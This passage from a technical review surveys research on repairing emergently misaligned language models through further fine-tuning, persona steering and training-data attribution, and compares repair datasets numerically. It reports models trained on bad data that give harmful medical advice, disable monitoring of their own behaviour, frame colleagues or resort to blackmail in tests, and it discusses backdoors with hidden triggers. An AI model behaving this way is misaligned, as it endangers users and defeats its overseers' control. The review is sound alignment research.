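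L = Σₜ KL( P_teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when the two agree.

In distillation, the answer doesn't have to be a good one, because its text only supplies the places where the student is compared with the undamaged model. For example, the bad reply about sertraline ends by telling the user "you can simply stop taking the pills". SFT on this reply makes the word "simply" more likely after "you can". Distillation on the same reply trains the student to match the undamaged model's probabilities at that point, so it might learn to continue with "talk to your doctor".

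For this test, Askin and colleagues used 800 of the harmful examples that had damaged each model as repair text. On medical and financial prompts, the average misalignment rate of the Llama models fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. When the text came instead from the teacher's own answers to the 240 varied prompts, the rate fell to 0.4%. They report similar results for Qwen3-14B, but the Llama figures are safer evidence because Qwen's four rates after training on harmful text are identical to Llama's four rates after training on harmless text, which looks like a copying error.

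So a model can recover while training on the same prompts and words that damaged it, as long as the targets come from a well-behaved model. This method requires access to a well-behaved model that uses the same set of tokens, such as a checkpoint saved before the damage.

Ordinary SFT on the undamaged model's answers to the 240 prompts also worked, restoring Llama and Olmo to nearly their original level. Askin and colleagues drew five answers to each prompt, did no filtering, and trained for three epochs. The data is closer to ordinary chat than the twelve repair sets are, since the prompts include cooking, travel and philosophy. But another model had labelled a third of the prompts, such as "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", as leaving obvious room for a harmful answer. A damaged model is likely to answer such prompts badly, so training on good answers can correct those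 errors.

An experiment that spread misalignment instead of repairing it suggests that some harmless data would make poor repair data. Askin and colleagues had misaligned teacher models write answers, removed the visibly misaligned ones, and trained undamaged Llama models on the rest. Training on answers to varied prompts raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to 57.6%. Training on answers to maths problems raised it only to 25.6%, even though there were about six times as many of them. Askin and colleagues suggest that the behaviour has few places to appear in maths answers, and so few chances to be passed on. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, maths answers would also repair a model slowly, but they did not test maths as repair data.

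### Data further from the defect

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tried repair data with a much weaker connection to the defect. They made four sets of 2,000 examples each:

- correct financial advice
- correct medical advice
- general knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark
- a self-recognition task, in which the model reads a news article and two summaries, one its own and one by Claude, and answers "1" or "2" to say which is its own

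They first applied these sets to GPT-4.1, which had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Although none of the four sets involves taste in art, each lowered the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. These figures are averages over five training seeds.

The score is the average of four equally weighted measures. Two are the error rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the misalignment rate on the usual eight open-ended questions. The other two come from scenarios in which the model could disable the monitoring of its own behaviour or frame a human colleague. After the self-recognition repair, the TruthfulQA error was still 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 after the other three repairs. That error adds about 0.06 to the model's average, and the other three measures together add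 at most 0.02, so most of the remaining score comes from factual errors.

Tagade and colleagues tested the four repair sets on two open models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, after damaging each with three datasets in turn: aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Correct advice worked best on both models. On Qwen, both kinds brought misalignment close to its original level for all three defects, but more misalignment remained on Seed. Self-recognition was the weakest repair on Qwen, but on Seed it worked better than the general knowledge questions for all three defects.

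Correct advice did best even on the models that had learned aesthetic preferences, which it doesn't match. So its advantage on the other two defects, which came from bad advice, may not be due to matching. Advice may simply be better repair data than exam questions or choices between summaries.

The advice sets may also have contained more answer text, because Tagade and colleagues matched the number of examples in each set but not their length. A self-recognition answer is a single digit, so 2,000 of them contribute roughly 2,000 answer tokens to the loss. If the advice averaged 68 tokens per answer, as Epifano's corrections did, 2,000 examples would contribute 136,000. We can't tell from this comparison whether the advice worked better because of its content or its length. Still, it is striking that about 2,000 digits repaired GPT-4.1 as far as they did.

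Tagade and colleagues also used the sets before the damaging training, to see whether they would prevent the defect. The choice of set mattered more here than it did for repair. On Qwen, training first on correct financial or medical advice made the later damage from risky financial advice worse, so data that repairs a model well doesn't necessarily protect it in advance.

A smaller project used repair data that resembled the test more than the defect. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous medical advice, then repaired it with 1,600 questions and answers based on optimistic essays about AI. They report that the model returned to its original level on the test after four epochs. But some of the standard test questions are about the model's thoughts on humans and AI, and the repair data trains the model to answer such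 questions cheerfully. The model could therefore have improved on the test without giving safer medical advice. When comparing repair sets, it matters how closely each one resembles the test as well as the defect.

### How much each level of match adds

Epifano repaired the same damaged models with three kinds of data, using 1,712 examples of each, so we can measure how much a closer match helps. The first set was the corrections of bad medical advice described earlier, the second was correct answers to new medical prompts, and the third was ordinary exchanges from UltraChat, a large collection of chat data. Each repair took 107 steps.

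| Repair data | What it shares with the bad data | Misalignment rate | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | Nothing | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical prompts | Subject and task | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Corrected answers to the original prompts | Prompts, subject and task | 2.4% | 75.0 |
| The original model, for comparison | – | 0.64% | 85.5 |

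Epifano chose chat examples whose answers were about as long as the corrections, which guards against the length effect that Rao and colleagues found. The chat answers totalled 130,000 tokens, compared with 116,000 for the corrections and 113,000 for the other medical answers, so a shortage of training text can't explain why the chat set did worse.

Subtracting each rate from the one before it shows what each closer match adds:

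- any good chat data: 28.5 − 14.9 = 13.6 points
- correct answers in the subject area: 14.9 − 2.5 = 12.4 points
- the exact prompts: 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1 points

These figures rest on three training seeds, which Epifano again compared one by one. If the three differences between two repairs have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is

d ± 4.30 × s ÷ √3

The multiplier is so large because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. With many seeds it would be about 1.96.

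The corrections beat ordinary chat by 12.5 points, with an interval from 5.8 to 19.2, so the advantage is real but its size is uncertain. They beat the other medical answers by only 0.1 points, with an interval from 1.5 points in their favour to 1.3 against. Epifano had decided beforehand to treat differences of less than 4.5 points as negligible, and the whole interval lies well inside that margin. With a third judge model, the advantage was 0.6 points, and all three seeds favoured the corrections. Epifano's planned comparisons did not include the 13.6 points from ordinary chat.

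There was also little room for the exact prompts to do better. The other medical answers had already brought the rate down to 2.5%, and the original model's rate was 0.64%, so even a complete repair would have lowered the rate by less than two more points. A fairer test would compare the two sets after 20 or 30 steps, when both rates were probably still falling.

#### Why the order of subtraction matters

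The calculation attributes 13.6 points to ordinary chat because it counts chat first. If it counted the medical answers first, it would attribute 26.0 points to them, the drop from 28.5% to 2.5%. Further training on ordinary chat could then account for at most the 1.9 points that still separated the model from the original. The effects overlap because a correct medical answer is also an example of a helpful assistant answering a question properly.

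Comparing the repair data in order from least to most specific shows how much a developer gains by learning more about the defect. In this experiment, a developer who knew nothing about the cause could have removed 13.6 points. Knowing that the trouble came from medical advice would have let them remove another 12.4, and finding the exact prompts would have added almost nothing. These differences don't divide the repair into separate causes, though, so they don't show that half of the misalignment was "generic" and half was "medical".

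Comparing the rates as ratios also gives a different result. Ordinary chat cut the rate by a factor of 1.9, and the medical answers produced a rate 6 times lower than ordinary chat did. By this measure, switching from ordinary chat to the right subject matters much more than going from no repair to ordinary chat.

Ordinary chat might have caught up with more training. If every further 107 steps had cut the rate by the same factor of 1.9, it would have reached 2.5% after about 400 steps. This extrapolates from only two points, and the rate could equally have levelled off. But a set that repairs a model four times more slowly would still be useful to a developer who has plenty of chat data but doesn't know what caused the defect.

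The chat data may also have been at a disadvantage here. Half of the examples in the damaging run came from UltraChat too, so the models had learned to answer that kind of prompt normally while giving bad medical advice. More UltraChat examples would have corrected little. Ordinary chat data might work better on a model whose damaging data contained no such examples.

The 12.4-point step also doesn't isolate the effect of the subject. The medical sets contain requests for the same kind of advice as the bad data, so they match its task as well as its subject. The style of the answers may matter too. In a separate experiment, Epifano edited the training mixture before the damaging run. Model-written answers about topics such as bicycles and home improvement reduced misalignment more than human answers on those topics did.

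### Choosing repair data by level of match

The experiments used different doses and tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but together they cover every level of match.

| Level of match | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts | Epifano | No measurable gain over new prompts on the same subject |
| The same subject and task, new prompts | Epifano | 2.5% after 1,712 examples |
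| The subject or the task, but not both | Askin and colleagues | Near zero in most cases after 4,100 examples |
| Neither, but careful answers to questions where bad advice could do harm | Askin and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Near zero in most cases after 4,100 examples; 0.5% after 140 in one case |
| Neither, and of a quite different kind | Tagade and colleagues | Close to the original level on GPT-4.1, weaker on two open models |
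| Ordinary chat | Epifano | 14.9% after 1,712 examples |

A developer who knows the subject of the bad data can therefore write new examples on that subject without finding the exact prompts. If the subject is unknown, it is better to train on careful answers to a wide range of questions on which a damaged model might give harmful advice than on whatever chat data is available. Askin and colleagues' 240 prompts are a good template for such a set.

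Matching the repair data to the defect matters more if the training also damaged a particular skill. Wang and colleagues saw this with insecure code, and Epifano saw it with medical answers. The corrections left the medical answers about 15 points better than ordinary chat did, although the interval is wide, from 1 to 28 points. Even the corrected model stayed 10.5 points below the original. A repair set for a medical assistant should include medical examples.

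All these results concern emergently misaligned models, and most of the rates come from standard open-ended questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model fine-tuned on good data can look aligned on such questions and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. This is a particular concern with unmatched repair data, which may contain none of those cues. Askin and colleagues' distillation repairs offer some reassurance, because their tests included held-out prompts of the same kind as the ones that had damaged each model, and the Llama models still averaged only 0.4% after training on varied harmless text. But a model might have picked up cues other than subject and task, and backdoors can survive far more unmatched training than any of these repairs used.

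## Why a little unrelated data can be enough

Correct health advice has no obvious connection to insecure code, so it is odd that the one should repair a model damaged by the other. Researchers have proposed or implied four explanations:

- **A shared switch.** The model could already represent a misaligned character. Bad data turned that character up, and good data on almost any subject turns it down.
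- **A disturbed character.** Bad data disrupted the model's usual character as an assistant, and training it to act normally restores that character.
- **Restored capability.** Bad data weakened certain skills, and good behaviour comes back along with them.
- **Forgetting.** Further training on anything overwrites whatever the model learned last.

More than one of these could be true. They make different predictions about which data should work and when the defect should return.

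| Explanation | Unmatched data that should repair the model | When the defect should return |
|---|---|---|
| Shared switch | Any answers that the misaligned character would be unlikely to give | When later training or a prompt turns the character up again |
| Disturbed character | Any task that has the model act as its usual self | When something disturbs the character again |
| Restored capability | Only data that exercises a weakened skill | When the skill weakens again |
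| Forgetting | Any data that changes the weights enough | Only after new training on bad data |

### A shared internal switch

The evidence for a switch began with the toxic persona, the direction that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. At each token, the autoencoder approximates the activations a, the numbers that a layer of the model produces, as a sum of a few learned directions d:

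a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with nearly all the f's equal to zero

Each f measures how active its direction is, and only 64 directions can be active at any token. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ordinary pretraining text because they expected the concepts that guide generalization to form during pretraining.

The toxic persona direction also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. Several of the other nine directions that best controlled misalignment relate to sarcasm.

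Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting the persona nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI reports that this removed less of the misalignment in a model trained on bad legal advice.

Another test suggests why fine-tuning turns this direction up. Wang and colleagues added the direction to the original GPT-4o and measured the loss on each training set without changing any weights. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore lower its loss by making the persona more active, whatever the subject. Training on good advice should make it less active, and a repair with unmatched data depends on that effect.

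The persona became less active during both repairs, but after the repair with health advice it remained more active than in the original model, even though little misalignment was left. In a separate experiment, making 5% of a training set malicious raised the persona's activity while the misalignment rate was still zero. A repaired model can therefore pass the standard test while the persona is still partly active, and it may be easier to misalign again.

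Similar directions exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them nearly back to normal.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training it on bad data. The model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut the misalignment rate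 from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the persona helps misalignment form, although the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice under this treatment. The persona matters less once the model is misaligned, since removing it then eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to edit it out of the weights, but the edited model became misaligned again at the same strength of steering as the unedited one.

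*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar limit. Penalizing changes in a chosen set of misalignment features prevented emergent misalignment during one epoch of training, but the misalignment appeared with longer training. The evidence suggested that it arose through other directions in the same layer that the chosen features did not cover.

#### Why training turns a general switch

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and still behave well otherwise, but that ordinary training doesn't produce this result. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not keep the misalignment narrow, so they had to add a KL divergence penalty that discouraged the model from changing its predictions on other subjects.

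For a weight change of a given size, the general solution lowered the training loss more than the narrow one. It was also more stable, in that small disturbances raised its loss less. Training that favours small weight changes when fitting the bad answers will therefore tend to make the model bad in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

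The same reasoning may apply to repair. If a model can fit a few hundred good health answers most easily by behaving better in general, it will improve on other subjects too. This is an inference, because Soligo and colleagues measured damage, not repair. They also caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't used them to predict how a new model will generalize.

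#### Evidence against a single switch

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment depends on how closely a prompt resembles the bad training data, which should matter little if one switch controlled everything. The researchers measured how far 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully lay from the average of the bad data in the undamaged model's activations. After training, more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, the researchers averaged the scores over groups of prompts and reported the best layer for each combination, both of which tend to make a correlation stronger. Models merely instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

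They also tested whether different kinds of bad data produce the same direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

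Soligo and colleagues had reported similarities above 0.8, mostly among models trained on advice. Both results make sense if the bad data's format affects which directions training strengthens. The repair of GPT-4o with health advice still shows that a correction can carry over from advice to code. Most plausibly, training strengthens a group of related directions, some of them common to many kinds of bad data. Unmatched data would then remove most of the misalignment on ordinary questions, and any that remained would appear mainly on prompts like the bad data.

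### A disturbed default character

Tagade and colleagues think that emergent misalignment destabilizes the model's normal character instead of replacing it with an evil one. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped the answers by similarity. Undamaged models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most misaligned models gave many kinds, sometimes dozens, and often failed to name their real developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code seemed normal at first, but its answers also became inconsistent when the researchers told it to respond as a Python string.

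The misaligned models also lost the ability to recognize their own writing. On the self-recognition task, nearly all of them picked their own summary about half the time, no better than guessing.

To test whether this disturbance causes misalignment, the researchers trained models on the self-recognition task with random labels. This made Qwen and Seed more misaligned, whether it came before or after the bad data. But half the random labels were wrong, so the models were also learning to give wrong answers, which can cause misalignment on its own. Random labels on a task unrelated to identity would be a useful control.

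In another test, Qwen was trained on bad data without the default instruction that tells it its name. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. This suggests that bad data does more harm when the model learns it as part of its usual character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested whether damaged models can still play other characters. The models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before. Across four model families, the repeatability of the answers fell by 75% on average.

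Training on secure code had some of the same effects, however. It lowered repeatability by 60%, and GPT-4o chose extreme ratings 48% of the time. Yet neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 became less aligned, so an unstable character is not enough to make a model misaligned. The secure-code training that repaired GPT-4o might even leave it worse at playing characters than before.

The repair results don't single out this explanation either. Self-recognition training repaired models, but so did training on exam questions and correct advice, which have no special connection to the model's character. As the explanation predicts, self-recognition training worked less well on the GPT-4.1 model with intact self-descriptions than on a model with fragmented ones, but this compares only two models.

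A disturbed character and a shared switch may be two descriptions of the same change. Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad data strengthened features for deceptive and manipulative characters and weakened features for the assistant's identity. In Nadaf's experiments, the reckless-speaker directions partly overlapped with the direction for the assistant character. Removing only the part that didn't overlap still prevented misalignment completely, so the two are at least partly separate.

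### Restored capability

The best evidence for restored capability comes from a task unrelated to ethics. Tagade and colleagues taught misaligned Qwen models to count the words in a summary and answer with the number. They reasoned that this training would help only where the bad data had made word counting worse.

| Bad data | Effect on word counting | Misalignment after word-count training |
|---|---|---|
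| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | Much worse | Partly reversed |
| Risky financial advice | Slightly worse | Largely reversed |
| Bad medical advice | Better | Not reversed |

The medical result fits the prediction well and shows that not every set of correct answers repairs a model. The financial result fits less well, because a large repair came with a slight loss of skill. The researchers suggest that word-count training also restored other skills, but a model has so many skills that this explanation could fit almost any result.

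There is little sign of a general loss of ability. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU in any of their four model families, and Epifano's misaligned models kept their scores on medical exams. If a lost capability causes misalignment, it must be one that these tests don't measure.

Word counting may also have worked simply because training changes a model more when its loss is high. A model that counts badly has a high loss on the task, so it changes more than one that already counts well. The medical model may have stayed misaligned because its training had little effect, not because it had no skill to restore. Measuring how far the weights moved in each run would help distinguish these two explanations.

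### Forgetting

Fine-tuning often makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier, which may be why such different data can repair it. If forgetting is the explanation, the repair should depend only on how much further training the model gets, not on what the data contains.

In Epifano's comparison, medical answers removed much more of the misalignment than ordinary chat did in the same number of steps. Forgetting could explain some or all of the improvement from chat, but not the advantage of the medical answers. Even the improvement from chat may have another cause, since the chat examples also show an assistant behaving well.

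The random-label experiment is stronger evidence. Self-recognition training and its random-label version used the same kind of prompts and the same number of one-digit answers. Correct labels made Qwen and Seed less misaligned, while random labels made them more misaligned. Random labels are impossible to predict, so the loss stays high and the weights should keep changing. If every large change to the weights erased the defect, random labels should have worked at least as well as correct ones.

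Some forgetting may also occur. Measuring it would require data that changes the weights as much as a real repair does but carries no information about good or bad behaviour.

### A toy model of a cue

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how unmatched data can fix a model's general behaviour and miss a defect tied to a cue. Suppose that the log-odds of misbehaving, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), are

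s + c·x

where x is 1 if a certain cue is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The number s is the general tendency to misbehave, and c is the extra effect of the cue. The damaged model has s = −1 and c = 4, so it misbehaves 27% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it.

Training on a good answer has the loss −log(1 − p). Its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each number, is

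- p for s
- p·x for c

Without the cue, x is 0, so the gradient on c is zero. Such examples can only lower s, however many the repair set contains. If they lower it to −5, the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the cue but still 27% with it. The cue multiplies the odds of misbehaving by about 55, as it did before the repair.

More data without the cue would eventually help, because s would fall low enough to outweigh c. But the gradient on s equals p, which is now tiny, so s falls slowly. The last column below gives the training needed for each stage relative to the first repair, assuming many small steps at a constant learning rate.

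| Stage | s | c | Misbehaviour without the cue | Misbehaviour with the cue | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | −1 | 4 | 27% | 95% | – |
| Repair without the cue | −5 | 4 | 0.7% | 27% | 1 |
| Then more data without the cue | −9 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 53 |
| Or instead, data with the cue | −7 | 2 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.5 |

After the first repair, examples with the cue work about 100 times faster than examples without it. The toy model also shows how a defect could return. If later training raised s from −5 back to −1, the model would again misbehave 95% of the time when the cue is present, because the first repair never changed c.

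Real networks differ from this model in ways that can help or hurt a repair. The most helpful difference is that they have no separate weight for each cue. The same weights process prompts with and without the cue, so training on one kind of prompt usually changes behaviour on the other. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and those it caused on unrelated test prompts. Unmatched data will therefore often weaken a cue's effect as well, especially if the cue is common, such as a subject.

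The distance results of Li, Dai and colleagues show that cues in real prompts are also a matter of degree. Cues can be hard to recognize too, so a developer may not know which ones to put in the repair data. When the same researchers added one or a few random tokens to standard test questions, the harm scores for a single question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model.

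A real general tendency is also more complex than a single number. Nadaf's partial removal and the return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* both suggest that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a repair could disable some and leave others intact.

### Which defects should yield to any good data

Unmatched data can repair a defect if the damaged model answers some of the prompts in that data badly, and if correcting those answers also changes its answers to the prompts where the defect matters. Emergent misalignment usually meets both conditions, because it shows up on many subjects and the model's earlier good behaviour is still recoverable. Similarly, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests in general can relearn to refuse them on one topic from a few requests on others.

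A backdoor with a rare trigger fails the first condition. The model already behaves well without the trigger, so training on ordinary good data has almost nothing to correct. The same should be true of the narrow misalignment that Soligo and colleagues produced with their penalty. Training on good financial advice should do little for a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise normal, although it would repair an emergently misaligned model. Trying this on both kinds of model would directly test the shared switch.

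Damaged skills don't meet the second condition. Examples of general good behaviour don't teach a model how to write secure code or when a patient should reduce a drug gradually. If the bad data has replaced that knowledge, or the model never had it, the repair set has to teach it. A single model can have both kinds of defect, as Epifano's did.

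## Tracing the defect to training data and correcting that data

The repairs described so far train a damaged model further. A developer who still has the training data can also look for the examples that caused the defect, delete or correct them, and retrain the model from the point before the damage. The usual way to look for them is training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a chosen behaviour. Deleting the top-ranked examples has often made little difference. Correcting bad examples usually helps more, but much of the benefit comes from adding good answers to the training data, whichever prompts they answer.

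### How the methods rank examples

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use the standard formula

influence = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where φ is a measure of the behaviour, ℓ is the loss on the example, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The calculation has three steps:

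1. Compute −∇ℓ, the direction in which training on the example pushes the weights.
2. Multiply it by H⁻¹. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the other examples hold the weights in place.
3. Multiply the result by ∇φ. The product is positive if the push strengthens the behaviour.

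H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers use an approximation such as EK-FAC. Gradient similarity is a simpler method that skips the second step and compares the two gradients directly, by their dot product or by their cosine, which does not depend on their lengths.

These choices can change the ranking. In a made-up example, a model has two weights, and raising either one strengthens the behaviour by the same amount, so ∇φ is (1, 1). The other training data constrains the first weight ten times as strongly as the second.

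| Score | Example A, which pushes the weights by (2, 0) | Example B, which pushes them by (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.2 | 1 |

The measure φ must also be chosen carefully. Paulo and colleagues drew ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model, had a judge score them, and subtracted the question's average score from each answer's score. This contrasts misaligned answers with aligned ones and cancels out what all the answers share, such as being in English.

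Probes use the model's activations instead of gradients. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a model write some answers that strongly showed a behaviour and others that showed its opposite. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their activations, then scored each training document by how far its average activation lay in the classifier's direction. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed mathematically that such scores roughly approximate an influence function. Their fastest version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the influence function took 1,161 seconds.

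A content judge reads each training example and rates it against a description of the behaviour. It needs no access to the damaged model, but it rates only the text and does not measure how training on that text changes the model.

Which method is cheapest depends on the amount of data. Epifano paid a few dollars for a judge to rate 13,698 examples, while scoring them with all the attribution methods took 11.7 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) puts the cost for 378,341 examples at $500 with a judge, $320 with a gradient method and $30 with a probe. Retraining the model to test a ranking can cost more than any of these, as it did for Rosser and Lee.

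### Why deleting the top-ranked examples can fail

Rosser and Lee looked for the causes of seven behaviours in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published its training data:

- bold formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

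They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 documents, about 1% of the original fine-tuning data. They ranked the documents for each behaviour with EK-FAC, probes, other activation-based methods and a judge. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25%, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random.

Deletion clearly reduced only one of the seven behaviours, refusal. For the other six, the rankings generally did no better than chance. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use the phrase about valid feelings any less. Deletion guided by a probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly and the model had barely changed from its midtrained state.

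Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours instead of teaching them. The midtrained model may already have learned an assistant character that uses bold type and presents both sides, so any data that makes it act as an assistant would bring them all out. In support of this, they found that training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems also produced most of the behaviours. Refusal was again the exception, because it did not increase with coding data alone but appeared when they added the documents their methods had ranked highest for refusal.

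In one test, Rosser and Lee cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or the validation of feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught those two. Deletion still failed to remove the validation of feelings, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from a model without midtraining, which fits the hypothesis. Their short training run is also a limitation, because the resulting model's answers passed a basic usefulness test only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

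Another experiment shows how the remaining data can make up for deleted examples. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied three odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that they were wrong. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The trained model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from a larger Gemini model, but not when they were OLMo's original answers. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers, so Engels and Nanda concentrated on the other two.

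They then picked out the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Engels and Nanda think that related behaviour in the other Gemini answers can still teach the trait when the obvious examples are gone. Those answers may contain milder forms of the trait, or together they may suggest a character that has it. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so they suit behaviours that depend on a few particular examples, but not behaviours that any large enough part of the data would produce.

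The evidence for a specific cause is stronger for the date confusion than for the blackmail. Swapping answers on other groups of prompts changed the date confusion no more than expected, but almost every swap affected blackmail, so role-play prompts were only one of several sources of blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts involving refusals increased it.

### When deletion does work

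Deleting training examples can remove emergent misalignment if the deletions include nearly all the bad ones. Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chat exchanges. Each method chose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose the deleted examples | Bad examples left among the remaining 6,000 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
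| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

This was an easy test because the bad advice was very different from the chat data, and the number of deletions equalled the number of bad examples, which a developer wouldn't normally know. But it shows that the methods can work, so their failure on OLMo's ordinary behaviours was not simply due to faulty scoring. The activation-based method also left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did, yet resulted in half as much misalignment, so some bad examples must do more harm than others.

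Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest influence lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%. Deleting the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%, and deleting a random 20% barely changed it. They repeated each condition with 12 seeds.

The ranking therefore contained real information, but using it to choose which examples to delete helped little. A random 5% of the advice, or 295 examples, was enough to make the model as misaligned as the full set did. Removing a fifth of the data still leaves many times that number.

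Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The most influential group produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the data, and the least influential group about 20 points lower. Models also learned the narrow behaviour less well from low-influence examples, giving bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time after training on the bottom 20%, compared with about 95% after training on all the data. Some examples may therefore have low influence simply because the model learns less from them.

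Epifano's contrary finding is weak evidence against these results. The best attribution method in that study had no predictive value on twenty new groups of examples, but the test could hardly have validated any method. Epifano drew the groups at random, and random groups of 685 examples differ little in their total influence. Even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04 with the measured effects. The target was also narrow, since 67 of the 71 misaligned answers used came from one question about gender roles. Paulo and colleagues compared the extremes of the ranking, where an effect is easier to see.

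Other work supports the view that attribution can identify training examples that contribute to a defect. Epifano describes a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues on bad medical advice, in which deleting the most influential examples reduced misalignment about as much as deleting those flagged by a safety classifier. Kowal and colleagues trained models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Deleting the top-ranked examples substantially lowered a judge's score for "evil" behaviour on all four. They also fine-tuned on real conversations written by volunteers, which raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Using only the 5% of conversations that a probe ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions.

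Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-Guide* that standard influence functions, an attribution method, were ineffective at locating the training records that make a model toxic, so they developed a version that identifies harmful tokens instead.

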